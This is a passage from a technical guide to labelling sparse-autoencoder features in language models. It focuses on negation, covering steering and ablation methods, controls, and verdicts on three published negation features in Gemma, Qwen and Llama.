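Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this by calculating the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ first and adding it back after setting the activation to a chosen value $\alpha$. The reconstruction then cancels out, which leaves

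$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives zero ablation. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) keeps the reconstruction, but compares the steered output with the output from reconstruction alone and reports the effect of reconstruction separately. Adding the error back is simpler for studying a single feature.

The strength of steering is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector it changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average vector lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, each at the layer they steered. A coefficient of 10 is therefore 29% of the average length in Llama but less than 1% in Qwen.

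They also found that a feature's apparent effect can depend on the steering strength. One Gemma feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to questions about its interests contained a disclaimer such as "as an AI". At a coefficient of −200, the share fell to 61.1%, which fits the label. But the model also referred to itself as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6% without steering, and the text was just as fluent. Counting only disclaimers would have missed this change, so it's worth trying several strengths in both directions and reading the outputs as well as scoring them.

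It also matters which tokens are steered. Jørgensen and Hansen steer on every token, including the start-of-text marker, while Nguyen and colleagues steer only on the sentence to be translated. Steering only on that sentence is more informative for negation. If steering continues while the model writes, a feature that promotes the word "not" can add it to the output without changing how the model understood the original sentence. The start marker is also a bad place to intervene because massive activations often occur there.

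### Changing one property and leaving the others alone

A good intervention should change the property under test and leave other properties unchanged. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) scored interventions on both requirements, using facts about cities and other entities in Llama 2 7B. They ran the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but gave the feature the value it has in a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature represents the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

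The first score, Cause, is the share of cases in which the target property changes as intended. The second, Iso (for "isolate"), is the share in which the other properties stay the same. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}}{2}$$

An intervention that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, so its overall score, the average of the two, is 0.5. The separate scores are therefore more informative.

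For negation, the filler control provides a natural replacement. The labeller runs the model on "The lid was not metallic" but gives the feature its activations from "The lid was now metallic". Cause is the share of outputs that become affirmative, and Iso is the share that still describe a lid and call it metallic. For a sentiment feature, the labeller would exchange the feature's activations between "The guest was happy" and "The guest was sad", and Iso would require the output to remain affirmative.

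Changing polarity should leave the predicate and the rest of the content the same, but it can change composed sentiment. For example, removing "not" from "not happy" should make the sentiment more positive. Composed sentiment should change only as much as the new meaning requires, which is hardly at all for neutral predicates.

Four outcomes need separate measurements:

- **Polarity:** whether the output affirms or denies the original predicate. Counting "not" is insufficient, because the model may write "unclear" for "not clear".
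- **Sentiment:** how favourable the output is, preferably as judged by people, because a classifier may record an improvement whenever "not" disappears.
- **Content:** whether the output is still about the same thing.
- **Fluency:** whether the output is still normal text.

Nguyen and colleagues checked polarity, content and fluency but not sentiment. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), combines scores for the intended concept, the instruction and fluency into a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. This is useful for ranking methods, but a low mean doesn't show which of the three scores was low.

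The fluency of steered text is easy to overestimate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common checks for very short answers and repeated words passed some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. The model was reusing whole phrases, such as "I ponder on the nature of", which the checks didn't count as repetition. They recommend dividing the number of different words by the total number of words and comparing the result with that for unsteered answers to the same prompts.

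### Why "not terrible" is the decisive case

Suppose a labeller suppresses a feature while the model paraphrases "The food was not nice", and the model writes "The food was nice". The feature could represent negation or unfavourable sentiment, because suppressing either should make the output more favourable. Repeating the experiment with "The food was not terrible" distinguishes the two, because only suppressing a negation feature should make that output less favourable.

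| Original | Remove negation | Remove unfavourable composed sentiment | Turn bad words into good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| not nice | "nice": affirmative, better | better | no change |
| not terrible | "terrible": affirmative, worse | better | "not great": still negated, perhaps worse |
| terrible | no change | better | better |
| nice | no change | no change | no change |

"Not nice" and "not terrible" make a good pair because they are almost equally unfavourable, scoring −0.91 and −0.89 in the tweet-based scores that Hii quotes. An intervention on composed sentiment should therefore make both more favourable. Removing the negation should instead raise "not nice" to 1.15, the score for "nice", and lower "not terrible" to −1.85, the score for "terrible". "Not bad" is a weaker test because its score of 0.02 leaves little unfavourable sentiment to remove.

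Averaging the changes over both phrases would hide the difference. Removing negation perfectly raises the average by (2.06 − 0.96) / 2 = 0.55, which looks like a moderate improvement in sentiment, so the labeller has to report the result for bad predicates separately.

An intervention that removes negation from "The food was not terrible" should make the model's paraphrase both affirmative and worse. It should also leave "The food was terrible" unchanged, since there is no negation to remove. A worse paraphrase alone doesn't prove that the intervention removed negation, because changing sentiment could have the same effect. In an early layer, where a sentiment direction may reflect the valence of single words, steering towards good valence could turn "terrible" into "great" before the model combines it with "not". The paraphrase would then be "not great", which may be worse than "not terrible"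 but is still negated.

For example, if suppressing a feature makes 70 of 100 "not terrible" sentences affirmative and unfavourable but changes only 3 of 100 "terrible" sentences, the feature's direction affects negation. If 60 of the "not terrible" sentences and 65 of the "terrible" ones become favourable instead, the direction affects sentiment, even if the feature fires reliably on "not".

### Controls for the intervention

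Any large enough change to the residual stream will affect the output, so the first control is a set of random directions of the same length. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried 50 of them in Qwen, at a coefficient that was large relative to the original vectors, the variety of vocabulary fell to 65% of normal. The model usually kept to its task, however, and recipes for tomato soup still mentioned tomatoes or olive oil. The useful comparison is therefore how the feature and the random directions change the text. Random directions may make it worse, but they should rarely turn a negated sentence into a fluent affirmative one. In Nguyen and colleagues' translation experiments, they typically produced no such reversals.

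A sentiment direction provides a second control, which shows whether the test can detect a change in sentiment. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average vector for unfavourable texts from the average for favourable ones (the difference in means). All of the texts should be affirmative, so that the direction doesn't also capture negation. Adding it should make the model treat both "terrible" and "not terrible" as more favourable.

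A single SAE feature is less reliable as a sentiment control. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that ordinary SAEs can't have negative activations, so they tend to split a two-way concept such as sentiment into two features or lose one side of it. Ablating a feature for negative sentiment may therefore leave a neutral sentence rather than a positive one.

The third control is a set of features that fire as often and as strongly as the candidate. If the candidate fires on 0.2% of tokens and the control on 20%, ablating the control changes a hundred times as many tokens. The best controls also fire on the same tokens as the candidate, such as "not", because the position of a change can matter as much as its direction.

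### What happens when researchers remove single-token features

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a large-scale study of features tied to one word or its variants, as a feature that fires only on "not" would be. For the ablation experiments, they chose features whose decoder direction aligned much more closely with one token's embedding than with any other. They set each feature to zero wherever it was active in ordinary web text and measured the change in the model's logit for that token (its score before conversion into a probability). The controls were other features from the same SAE with similar average activations.

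Ablation lowered the token's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. The table gives the results for seven combinations of model and SAE family. GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections of SAEs, and BatchTopK is a variant of Top-K. The fourth column counts the layers where ablation also changed what the researchers could read from at least one later layer. The last column gives the share of features for which the token's rank no more than doubled immediately after ablation.

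| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Layers with later effects | Rank largely kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
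| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

The effect of ablating a feature depends on its layer. With GemmaScope in Gemma 2 2B, ablation lowered the average logit by 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.262 in the last quarter. But early ablations caused about seven times as much total disruption in the layers that followed. An early "not" feature could therefore matter to later processing even if ablating it hardly changes the score for "not".

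Cho and colleagues interpret the high figures for LlamaScope as redundancy, with other features still encoding the token's identity. That is plausible, but a rank can also stay the same because the ablation removed very little. They attribute the differences between families to training methods as well as the activation function. BatchTopK did better than GemmaScope's JumpReLU in a comparison of 627 matched pairs, but JumpReLU did better than Top-K in a comparison that varied only the activation function. The second result is weak because it comes from 142 features in a single layer, with a p-value of 0.036.

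The main result is also partly expected, because the Gemma models, like GPT-2, use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. Subtracting a direction that points towards a token's embedding therefore tends to lower that token's score. Cho and colleagues compared their features with others that were similarly aligned with an embedding. The effect remained significant in eight of nine combinations of layer and SAE, so alignment alone doesn't explain it.

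For a negation feature, the relevant outcome is again the shift in the model's preference between answers such as "frog" and "dog", not the change in the logit of "not". The logits of function words, the category that would include "not", dropped by 0.22 on average, which lowers the odds of the word coming next by about 20%. That doesn't show whether the model still treats the sentence as negated.

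### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng predict what a feature does from the weights, without running any text through the model, and then test the predictions by ablation. They list the tokens that the decoder direction promotes, and they multiply the encoder vector by the input embeddings to find the tokens that should activate the feature. They also multiply the decoder direction by the weight matrices of the next layer's attention heads. This shows whether the feature changes a token's "query", which affects which tokens it attends to, or its "key", which affects which later tokens attend to it.

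In Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any did in the early layers, but more than half did in the last one. When Liu and Deng ablated such features, the logit of the most closely associated token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the test, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features active at the same position.

The effects on attention were also large. The median ratio of a feature's effect to its control's was between 43 and 2,161 for features identified from the weights as affecting queries, and between 9 and 37 for those identified as affecting keys. These ratios may be too high, because the researchers tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most. They matched the controls on the length of the decoder direction, but the size of a feature's contribution also depends on its activation.

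This approach is useful for negation because attention has to carry information from "not" to later words. A feature on "not" could act by making "happy" attend to "not", without promoting any recognisable word. Its list of promoted tokens would look meaningless, and a labeller could easily dismiss it. The test is to ablate the feature on "not" and measure how strongly "happy" then attends to "not", compared with ablating another feature on the same token.

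### The dispute over steering with features

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs are poor tools for steering. They tested 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 models, using the automated labels on Neuronpedia. A language model judged the steered answers, with overall scores from 0 to 2. For each concept, they chose the best steering strength on five instructions and tested it on another five. Averaged over the four layers, steering with SAE features scored 0.165, steering with the difference in means scored 0.239, and asking the model to mention the concept scored 0.894.

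They also tried choosing features by how well their activations detected the concept in labelled text. This raised the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. This is perhaps the most useful result in the dispute for anyone labelling a negation feature. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

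Arad and colleagues replied that the problem was the choice of features. They kept only features with a high output score, which measures how strongly amplifying a feature promotes its own list of words. The table gives scores for Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights.

| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
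| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the scores in the original study. Their filtered features scored 86% higher than their own unfiltered ones at layer 20 and 21% higher at layer 31. The rest of the gain came before filtering, possibly from different instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail the test, while the other methods had to steer towards every concept.

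Jørgensen and Hansen instead changed the labels, matching features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a low threshold for the output score. For several of the forums, steering scores were close to LoRA's but below prompting's. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels accounted for most of the improvement. Clear topics such as baseball may also be easier to steer towards than many Neuronpedia labels, since prompting scores improved too.

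They chose a separate strength for each feature and say that Wu and colleagues used one value for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength separately for every concept, so this probably doesn't explain the better results.

The two replies show that SAE features can steer a model better than the original benchmark suggested, at least towards topics. Negation is a harder case because it isn't a topic. A feature can have a high output score because it makes the model write "not" more often, even if it doesn't reverse the meaning of anything. A feature that changes "amphibian" into "not an amphibian" has no fixed list of words to promote, so filtering by output score would probably discard it. Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero throughout the first half of Gemma 2's layers, but Nguyen and colleagues controlled polarity in Llama 3.1 with a feature from layer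 13 of 32. Negation features should therefore be chosen by their effect on polarity rather than by output score.

### What success and failure can mean

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature that way. Suppose a feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction the model uses for negation, and an ordinary "not" adds 5 units along the model's direction. Steering the feature with a coefficient of 50 adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 units, twice the natural amount. This could make affirmative sentences negative even if the feature represents something else.

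Ablation is better evidence of how the model normally uses the feature, because it removes only what the feature contributes in that sentence. If the feature's activation is 6, ablating it removes 1.2 of the 5 units, and the sentence will probably stay negated. If a feature reverses polarity under strong steering but has little effect when ablated, a cautious label is appropriate, such as "can reverse polarity when amplified". Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, although they still regard it as a good check on labels.

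A null result from ablation is also ambiguous. By layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, attention has already carried information about "not" to later tokens, so ablating a feature on the "not" token at that layer may change nothing. The information may also lie in other features or in the part of the activation vector that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give an example of features compensating for one another. They suppressed three Qwen features related to philosophy and to AI disclaimers while the model answered ordinary requests. Suppressing any one of them at a coefficient of −500 left recipes intact. Suppressing all three replaced ingredients and quantities with meaningless codes in 4 of 12 recipes, although the three features' directions were nearly at right angles.

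If ablating one candidate has no effect, the next step is to ablate all the leading candidates together, starting in an early layer. The joint ablation needs its own control. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed five other sets of three features, none of the 360 outputs contained the codes, but up to 54% of the outputs in a set broke down in other ways. A joint ablation supports a label of negation only if it makes negated sentences affirmative and leaves them fluent, and ablating the same number of comparable features does not do the same.

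## Judging three published negation features

Nguyen and colleagues found three SAE features that can each reverse the polarity of a translation: feature 331 in layer 4 of Gemma 3 4B, feature 43677 in layer 10 of Qwen3.5 9B and feature 12611 in layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with any of them usually makes negated sentences affirmative and affirmative sentences negated. There is much less evidence about what makes the features fire, so it only supports labels narrower than "negation".

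### How the researchers chose and scored the features

The main test set has 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. A language model wrote them on everyday subjects such as food and travel. The two sentences in a pair should differ only in a negation cue, which is always "not" in English, "không" in Vietnamese, "ne … pas" in French and "不" in Chinese. All the English sentences contain a form of "be" or a modal verb such as "will". This avoids pairs like "She likes tea" and "She does not like tea", where negation also adds "does".

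The researchers used 150 pairs to find directions, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test. No predicate appears in more than one of these groups.

They looked for features by comparing activations on the first token of the predicate, such as "finish" in "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They ranked each layer's features by how much more active the features were, on average, in negated English sentences, then steered with the top ten together. Steering this way worked well in three layers of Gemma, five of Qwen and two of Llama. They then tested the top ten features in each of those layers separately (30 candidates for Gemma, 50 for Qwen and 20 for Llama) and kept the one that steered each model most effectively. The final test used new predicates, so choosing the best of so many candidates shouldn't inflate the results.

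The final choice depended on what a feature does rather than when it fires. The ranking could also have missed a feature that fires on every "not" but never on the predicate.

When steering, they added or subtracted the direction at every token of the source sentence, but not at the instruction or the translation. A steered translation counted as a success if it had the intended polarity, was in the right language, was not repetitive or very short, and stayed close to the model's own translation of the other sentence in the pair. They left out sentences that the model translated with the wrong polarity before steering. For the short sentences, they determined polarity with rules based on explicit negation markers.

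They also tested 216 longer sentences, adapted from a standard translation benchmark, and used a language model to judge polarity and content. People then checked the steered outputs of Gemma 3 4B. On the short sentences, the human checkers agreed with the rules 96.5% of the time, and 27 of the 28 disagreements were successes that the rules had counted as failures. On the long sentences, they agreed with the model judge 93.7% of the time, but 106 of the 109 disagreements were failures that the judge had counted as successes. At that error rate, a reported success rate of 95% on long sentences would mean a true rate of about 89%.

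### What steering achieved

The table shows the percentage of short test sentences in which steering added negation, then the percentage in which it removed negation. The model translated English sentences into Vietnamese and all others into English.

| Source language | Gemma 331 | Qwen 43677 | Llama 12611 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0 / 91.0 | 97.0 / 95.0 | 83.8 / 91.0 |
| Vietnamese | 91.0 / 95.9 | 93.0 / 93.9 | 72.0 / 57.1 |
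| French | 97.0 / 95.0 | 99.0 / 97.0 | 87.0 / 92.0 |
| Chinese | 95.0 / 94.8 | 96.0 / 97.8 | 90.0 / 82.3 |
| Russian | 96.0 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 95.0 | 91.5 / 94.9 |
| Hindi | 95.0 / 86.9 | 97.0 / 92.0 | 86.6 / 94.3 |
| Arabic | 97.0 / 95.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 | 92.8 / 92.2 |
| Indonesian | 92.9 / 97.0 | 93.0 / 99.0 | 77.2 / 91.9 |

The researchers chose the features using English alone, so these results are good evidence that the decoder directions work across languages. With Llama in Vietnamese, however, removing negation succeeded in only 57.1% of cases. On the longer sentences, removal succeeded at least 91.6% of the time for every model and language, including Llama in Vietnamese. The longer test used different sentences and scoring, and it steered only the main clause. We can't tell which of these differences matters, so it's too early to say that the direction fails in Vietnamese. On the longer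 sentences, Llama's weaker results came from adding negation, which succeeded in 67.9% of French cases and 62.9% of Chinese ones.

For comparison, the researchers steered without an SAE, using a dense direction computed as the average difference between negated and affirmative activations. They then replaced it with five random directions of the same length. With these random directions, the median rate of adding a negation was 0% in all six models they tested and all four main languages, and the median rate of removing one was at most 8%. Because a random disturbance sometimes makes a model drop a negation but hardly ever makes it insert one, addition is stronger evidence than removal.

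The random directions were not an exact control for the SAE features, because the researchers tested them in the layers where the dense direction worked best (layer 10 in Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 in Qwen3.5 and layer 10 in Llama). The unsuccessful candidate features are a better comparison. They were also more active in negated sentences, and the researchers steered them in the same layers and with the same length of push as the successful features, but few strongly controlled polarity.

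That push was four times as long as the average difference between negated and affirmative activations in each of the three features' layers. In Gemma, its effect may have been even larger. At layer 10, one massive-activation dimension accounts for 85.5% to 92.6% of the squared length of the dense direction, although removing it hardly changes the flip rates. If layer 4 is similar and feature 331 has little weight on that dimension, steering pushed the remaining dimensions about 10 to 15 times as far as an ordinary negation does. The results show that the direction can control polarity, but they don't show how much the model relies on it in normal use.

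### What the activation counts show

Nguyen and colleagues also counted the tokens on which each feature fired in 150 negated and 150 affirmative sentences per language. They published the counts for a few representative tokens. The table gives some of these counts, with the one for negated sentences first. A dash means they didn't list the token.

| Token | Gemma 331 | Qwen 43677 | Llama 12611 |
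|---|---|---|---|
| English "not" | 132 / 0 | 132 / 0 | – |
| English full stop | – | 107 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| Vietnamese "không" | 150 / 0 | 150 / 0 | – |
| French "ne" | 118 / 0 | 118 / 0 | – |
| French "pas" | 150 / 0 | 150 / 0 | 69 / 0 |
| French full stop | – | 125 / 0 | 31 / 0 |
| Chinese "不" | 78 / 0 | 37 / 0 | – |

Feature 331 fired on "not" in 132 of the 150 negated English sentences and on "cannot" in the other 18. It also fired on "ne" or "n'" in all 150 negated French sentences.

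The zeros for "not" are weak evidence that a feature represents negation, because the affirmative sentences contain no "not". A feature that detects only the word would also score 132 to 0. Full stops occur in both kinds of sentence, so the zeros for full stops show that the Qwen and Llama features respond to something earlier in the sentence, although that could be just the presence of "not".

Counts by token can also hide how often a feature fires on predicates. Nguyen and colleagues describe the Llama feature as firing mostly on negated predicates, but the most frequent English token on its list is the full stop, while "read" has 5 firings and "easy" has 2. This doesn't contradict their description, because a feature that fired once on each of a hundred different predicates would have no predicate with a high count. To settle this, we would need the share of negated predicates on which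 the feature fires.

#### Firing without negation

In Vietnamese, feature 331 fired on "tôi" ("I" or "my") 29 times each in negated and affirmative sentences, and on the capitalised form 15 times in each. The equal counts are expected because "tôi" normally comes before the negator "không", but they mean the feature also fires where nothing has been negated. It may respond to the word "tôi", to the position just before the negator, or to the likelihood that "không" comes next. Sentences with other subjects, such as "cô ấy" ("she"), would help separate these explanations.

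The Chinese word "很" (hěn, "very") is a bigger problem for the negation label. Feature 331 fired on it 41 times in affirmative sentences and 3 times in negated ones. Chen (2009), in *On Mandarin Degree Adverbial Hen*, explains why the word is so common in plain affirmative sentences. When an adjective is the whole predicate, Mandarin normally requires a word such as "很" before it, even if the speaker doesn't mean "very". "他很高" can just mean "He is tall". Negation removes this need, so the negated sentence is "他不高", with "不" in place of "很".

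These Chinese pairs therefore contain an accidental filler control, and feature 331 doesn't fully pass it. It is unclear how badly the feature fails, because the researchers don't report how often "很" appeared. If each of the 150 affirmative sentences contained "很" at most once, the feature fired on at least 27% of its occurrences (41 of 150). If only 45 sentences contained it, the rate was 91%.

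The feature may represent the position before the predicate, or a grammatical function that "很" and "不" share. Chen argues that both words can mark a sentence as a statement, and that "很" is needed only when nothing else does so. *Mandarin hen and Universal Markedness in gradable adjectives* explains the grammar differently but also treats this use of "很" as nearly empty of meaning. The English pairs can't test either possibility, because the affirmative sentences have no word in the place of "not".

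The feature's activation on "很" may be weak. Adding the feature's direction makes sentences negative, yet Gemma translated all 100 affirmative Chinese test sentences as affirmative before steering. Either the feature contributes too little on "很" to reverse the meaning, or other parts of the model counteract it. The published counts include any activation above zero, so they can't show which is true.

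#### Steering where the feature hardly fires

The Vietnamese tokens listed for Llama's feature are "thích" ("like"), with 3 firings, and "đủ" ("enough") and "nghe" ("listen"), with 1 each. Yet adding the feature's direction to affirmative Vietnamese sentences negated 72.0% of them.

Control may be weak in Vietnamese because Llama represents Vietnamese negation somewhat differently. Even the dense direction that Nguyen and colleagues extracted from Vietnamese sentences removed negation in only 74.5% of cases. They suggest that infrequent firing may explain the weak control, but this is less likely because steering adds the same vector whether or not the feature fires.

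The SAE may also be part of the reason the feature doesn't fire. Its developers trained it on the base version of Llama, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. The Qwen SAE has the same mismatch, but the Gemma one doesn't. A labeller should check how well the SAE reconstructs the tuned model's activations on Vietnamese text before drawing strong conclusions from the feature not firing.

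### What the design leaves open

The test sentences contain no deliberate filler controls, so apart from the accidental test with "很", we can't tell whether activity on the cue reflects negation or a filled slot. They also contain only explicit verbal negation, with one main cue per language, so a feature that detects only "not" and its translations would fire on the negated sentences just as feature 331 does. Sentences with "never", "nobody" and "without" would distinguish such a feature from one for negation in general. Tariq and colleagues tested several cues, but on other features in another model.

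Steering doesn't resolve this question either. Adding a direction that means "the word 'not' appears here" would make the model translate "He is happy" as though the source were "He is not happy", and so would adding a direction that represents negation.

The researchers don't report how many predicates were favourable, unfavourable or neutral, and they didn't measure the sentiment of the output. Several of their examples negate favourable predicates, such as "happy with the price", "like" and "good at baking bread". If most of the predicates were favourable, removing negation would usually make a sentence more positive, which would hide any other effect the direction had on sentiment.

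The steering results still probably don't come from a direction for sentiment alone. Other examples have neutral predicates, such as "She is at the store" and "Schneider testified via videolink", and making such a sentence less favourable wouldn't normally negate it. The Gemma and Qwen directions have addition rates of 96% and 97% in English, so they must work on nearly every kind of predicate in the test set. A direction could still control negation and also shift sentiment, and the test with "not terrible" would detect that.

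Some translations that express negation without "not" seem to offer stronger evidence. In one, "He is dissatisfied with taking the high-speed rail" became "He is satisfied with the high-speed train". This fits either a negation direction or a sentiment direction, because the new sentence is also more favourable. In another, "Colleagues rarely order takeout" became "Colleagues often order takeout". This fits a sentiment direction less well, because ordering takeout more often isn't clearly good or bad.

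These results came from the dense direction in Qwen3 4B, not from any of the three SAE features. Across six models, the dense direction reversed 30 of 44 such cases. The Chinese sources also all contain explicit negation. "Dissatisfied" translates "不满意" ("not satisfied"), and "rarely" translates "不常" ("not often"). The examples therefore show that the direction does more than delete "not" from the output, but they don't show that it can reverse a source sentence with no negation cue. Testing that would require a source with a word such as "很少" ("seldom"), which doesn't contain "不".

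The researchers also didn't ablate the features, so we don't know whether the models need them. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show how to test this. They looked for features that make Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B start translating, and found 22 in each model that were active in all four language combinations they used. They then set each feature's activation to zero or doubled it, and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score.

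Only one feature in each model had the expected effects. In Gemma 2, doubling the activation of feature 5717 in layer 10 raised the score by 2.33 to 5.22 points, and zeroing it lowered the score by 0.49 to 5.85 points. The other 21 features had effects that were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction. They serve as a control because they had passed the same selection steps. A similar test of the three negation features would compare each with the other top-ranked features from its layer.

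Finally, all the steering results come from translation. The negated questions in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* could serve as a second task. If ablating feature 331 makes Gemma answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the feature affects more than translation.

### Verdicts on the three features

**Gemma feature 331** is best labelled "explicit negation markers in several languages; also fires on Chinese 很 and Vietnamese tôi". It fires on "không", "pas" and "不", so it doesn't detect only the English word, but it could still be detecting a list of translated negators. The position reading also remains open, particularly in Chinese. Composed sentiment can't explain the activity on "not", because the model hasn't yet processed the predicate. The simplest test is to compare the feature's average activation on "很" and "不" in the data already collected. If it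 is 1 on "很" and 20 on "不", the label can stay. If it is 15 and 20, the feature isn't specific to negation in Chinese, and the next test is English words that can fill the same position as "not", such as "now".

The case for negation is strongest for **Qwen feature 43677**. I would label it "explicit negation, on the marker and often later in the clause". It fires on full stops only in negated sentences, which position alone doesn't explain. Detecting the word "not" doesn't explain it either, unless the feature also records that a negator appeared earlier. But the pattern varies by language. The feature fired on the full stop in 71% of negated English sentences and 83% of French ones, compared with 7% in Vietnamese and 12% in Chinese. Testing it on twenty sentences such as "The word not has three letters.", which mention "not" without negating anything, could show that the label is wrong.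 If the feature fires as strongly there, on both "not" and the full stop, it detects the word and records that it appeared.

**Llama feature 12611** should have the cautious label "words after a negation marker, mainly in English, French and Chinese". Its published list doesn't include "not", which is evidence against the feature simply detecting that word. The label fits the feature's activity on French "pas", which comes after "ne", and Zhou and colleagues' finding that Llama builds a representation of the whole negated phrase. But the feature fires where the predicate is already available to the model, so the unfavourable sentiment of the combined phrase is a serious alternative explanation. The predicates with the highest Chinese counts are "喜欢" ("like") and "爱" ("love"), which become unfavourable when negated.

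The easiest check on the Llama label is to count how many of the 150 affirmative English sentences, which the researchers have released, are clearly unfavourable. This doesn't require running the model. The feature fired on the full stop in 55% of negated sentences and in none of the affirmative ones. If a sentiment feature fired at the same rate on unfavourable affirmative sentences, the chance of no firings in five of them would be 0.447⁵, or about 2%, so even five such sentences would count against the sentiment reading. If there are none, the crossed design is necessary.

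Another candidate in the Llama SAE is feature 15793, from the same layer, which Neuronpedia labels "negation phrases and words indicating absence or lack". The label is automated and the page has no example activations, so this is only a lead. It would be worth testing the feature on the Vietnamese sentences where feature 12611 does not fire.

### A form for reporting a feature

A report on a feature should describe when it fires separately from what it does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested an automated system that writes both descriptions. For 70.7% of the features with two reliable descriptions, the descriptions differed in meaning. One such feature fires on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute".

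Their score for the firing description has two parts that suit negation well. Coverage is the share of sentences fitting the description on which the feature fires. Boundary rejection is the share of near misses on which it does not fire. Each must reach 0.8. Suppose a feature labeled "negation" fires only on "not", and the test has equal numbers of sentences with "not", "never", "nobody", "without" and "no". Its coverage is only 0.2, even if it never fires on a near miss.

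The report also needs the exact name of the SAE, because Google's *Gemma Scope 2* includes SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels for the same layer, and feature 331 is a different feature in each. Repeating the ablation in a second SAE is especially important for function words like "not". Cho and colleagues matched features for the same token in two families of SAE for Gemma 2 2B and compared the number of layers in which each feature mattered. The two families agreed to within two layers for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of function words.

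The form below is filled in with the published results for feature 331 as an example. Tests that nobody has reported should stay on the form, marked as unreported.

| Item | What to record | Gemma feature 331 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and SAE | Model version; SAE release, site, layer, width and sparsity; whether the SAE was trained on that version | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned; Gemma Scope 2, residual stream, layer 4, width 16k, "big" sparsity setting; yes |
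| Selection | Ranking measure, token, number of candidates, separate test sentences | Mean difference at the predicate; best of 30 by steering; 100 new pairs per language |
| Firing by position | Rate and average activation at the cue, negated word and end of clause | Fires on the cue in all 150 negated English sentences; no averages or rates for other positions |
| Coverage | Firing rate for each negation cue | "Not" and "cannot" covered; "never", "nobody", "without" and affixes not reported |
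| Near misses | Firing rate on fillers, quoted "not", questions and "if" clauses | Fires on "很" in 41 affirmative cases; others not reported |
| Sentiment and topic | Polarity, valence and composed-sentiment contrasts, with standard errors; differences within documents | Not reported |
| Steering | Strength, tokens steered, controls; polarity, content, fluency and sentiment of the output | English: 96.0% addition, 91.0% removal; sentiment not reported |
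| Unfavourable predicates | Results for "terrible" and "not terrible", reported separately | Not reported |
| Ablation | Change in the model's preference, compared with similar features | Not reported |
| Replication | A second SAE, a second task and other languages | Eight source languages; translation only; no second SAE |
| Label: fires on | Narrowest description that fits the results | Explicit negation markers; also "很" and "tôi" |
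| Label: does | Effect under ablation and steering | Adds or removes negation in translation when steered; ablation unknown |
| What would change the label | Cheapest decisive test | Similar average activation on "很" and "不" |
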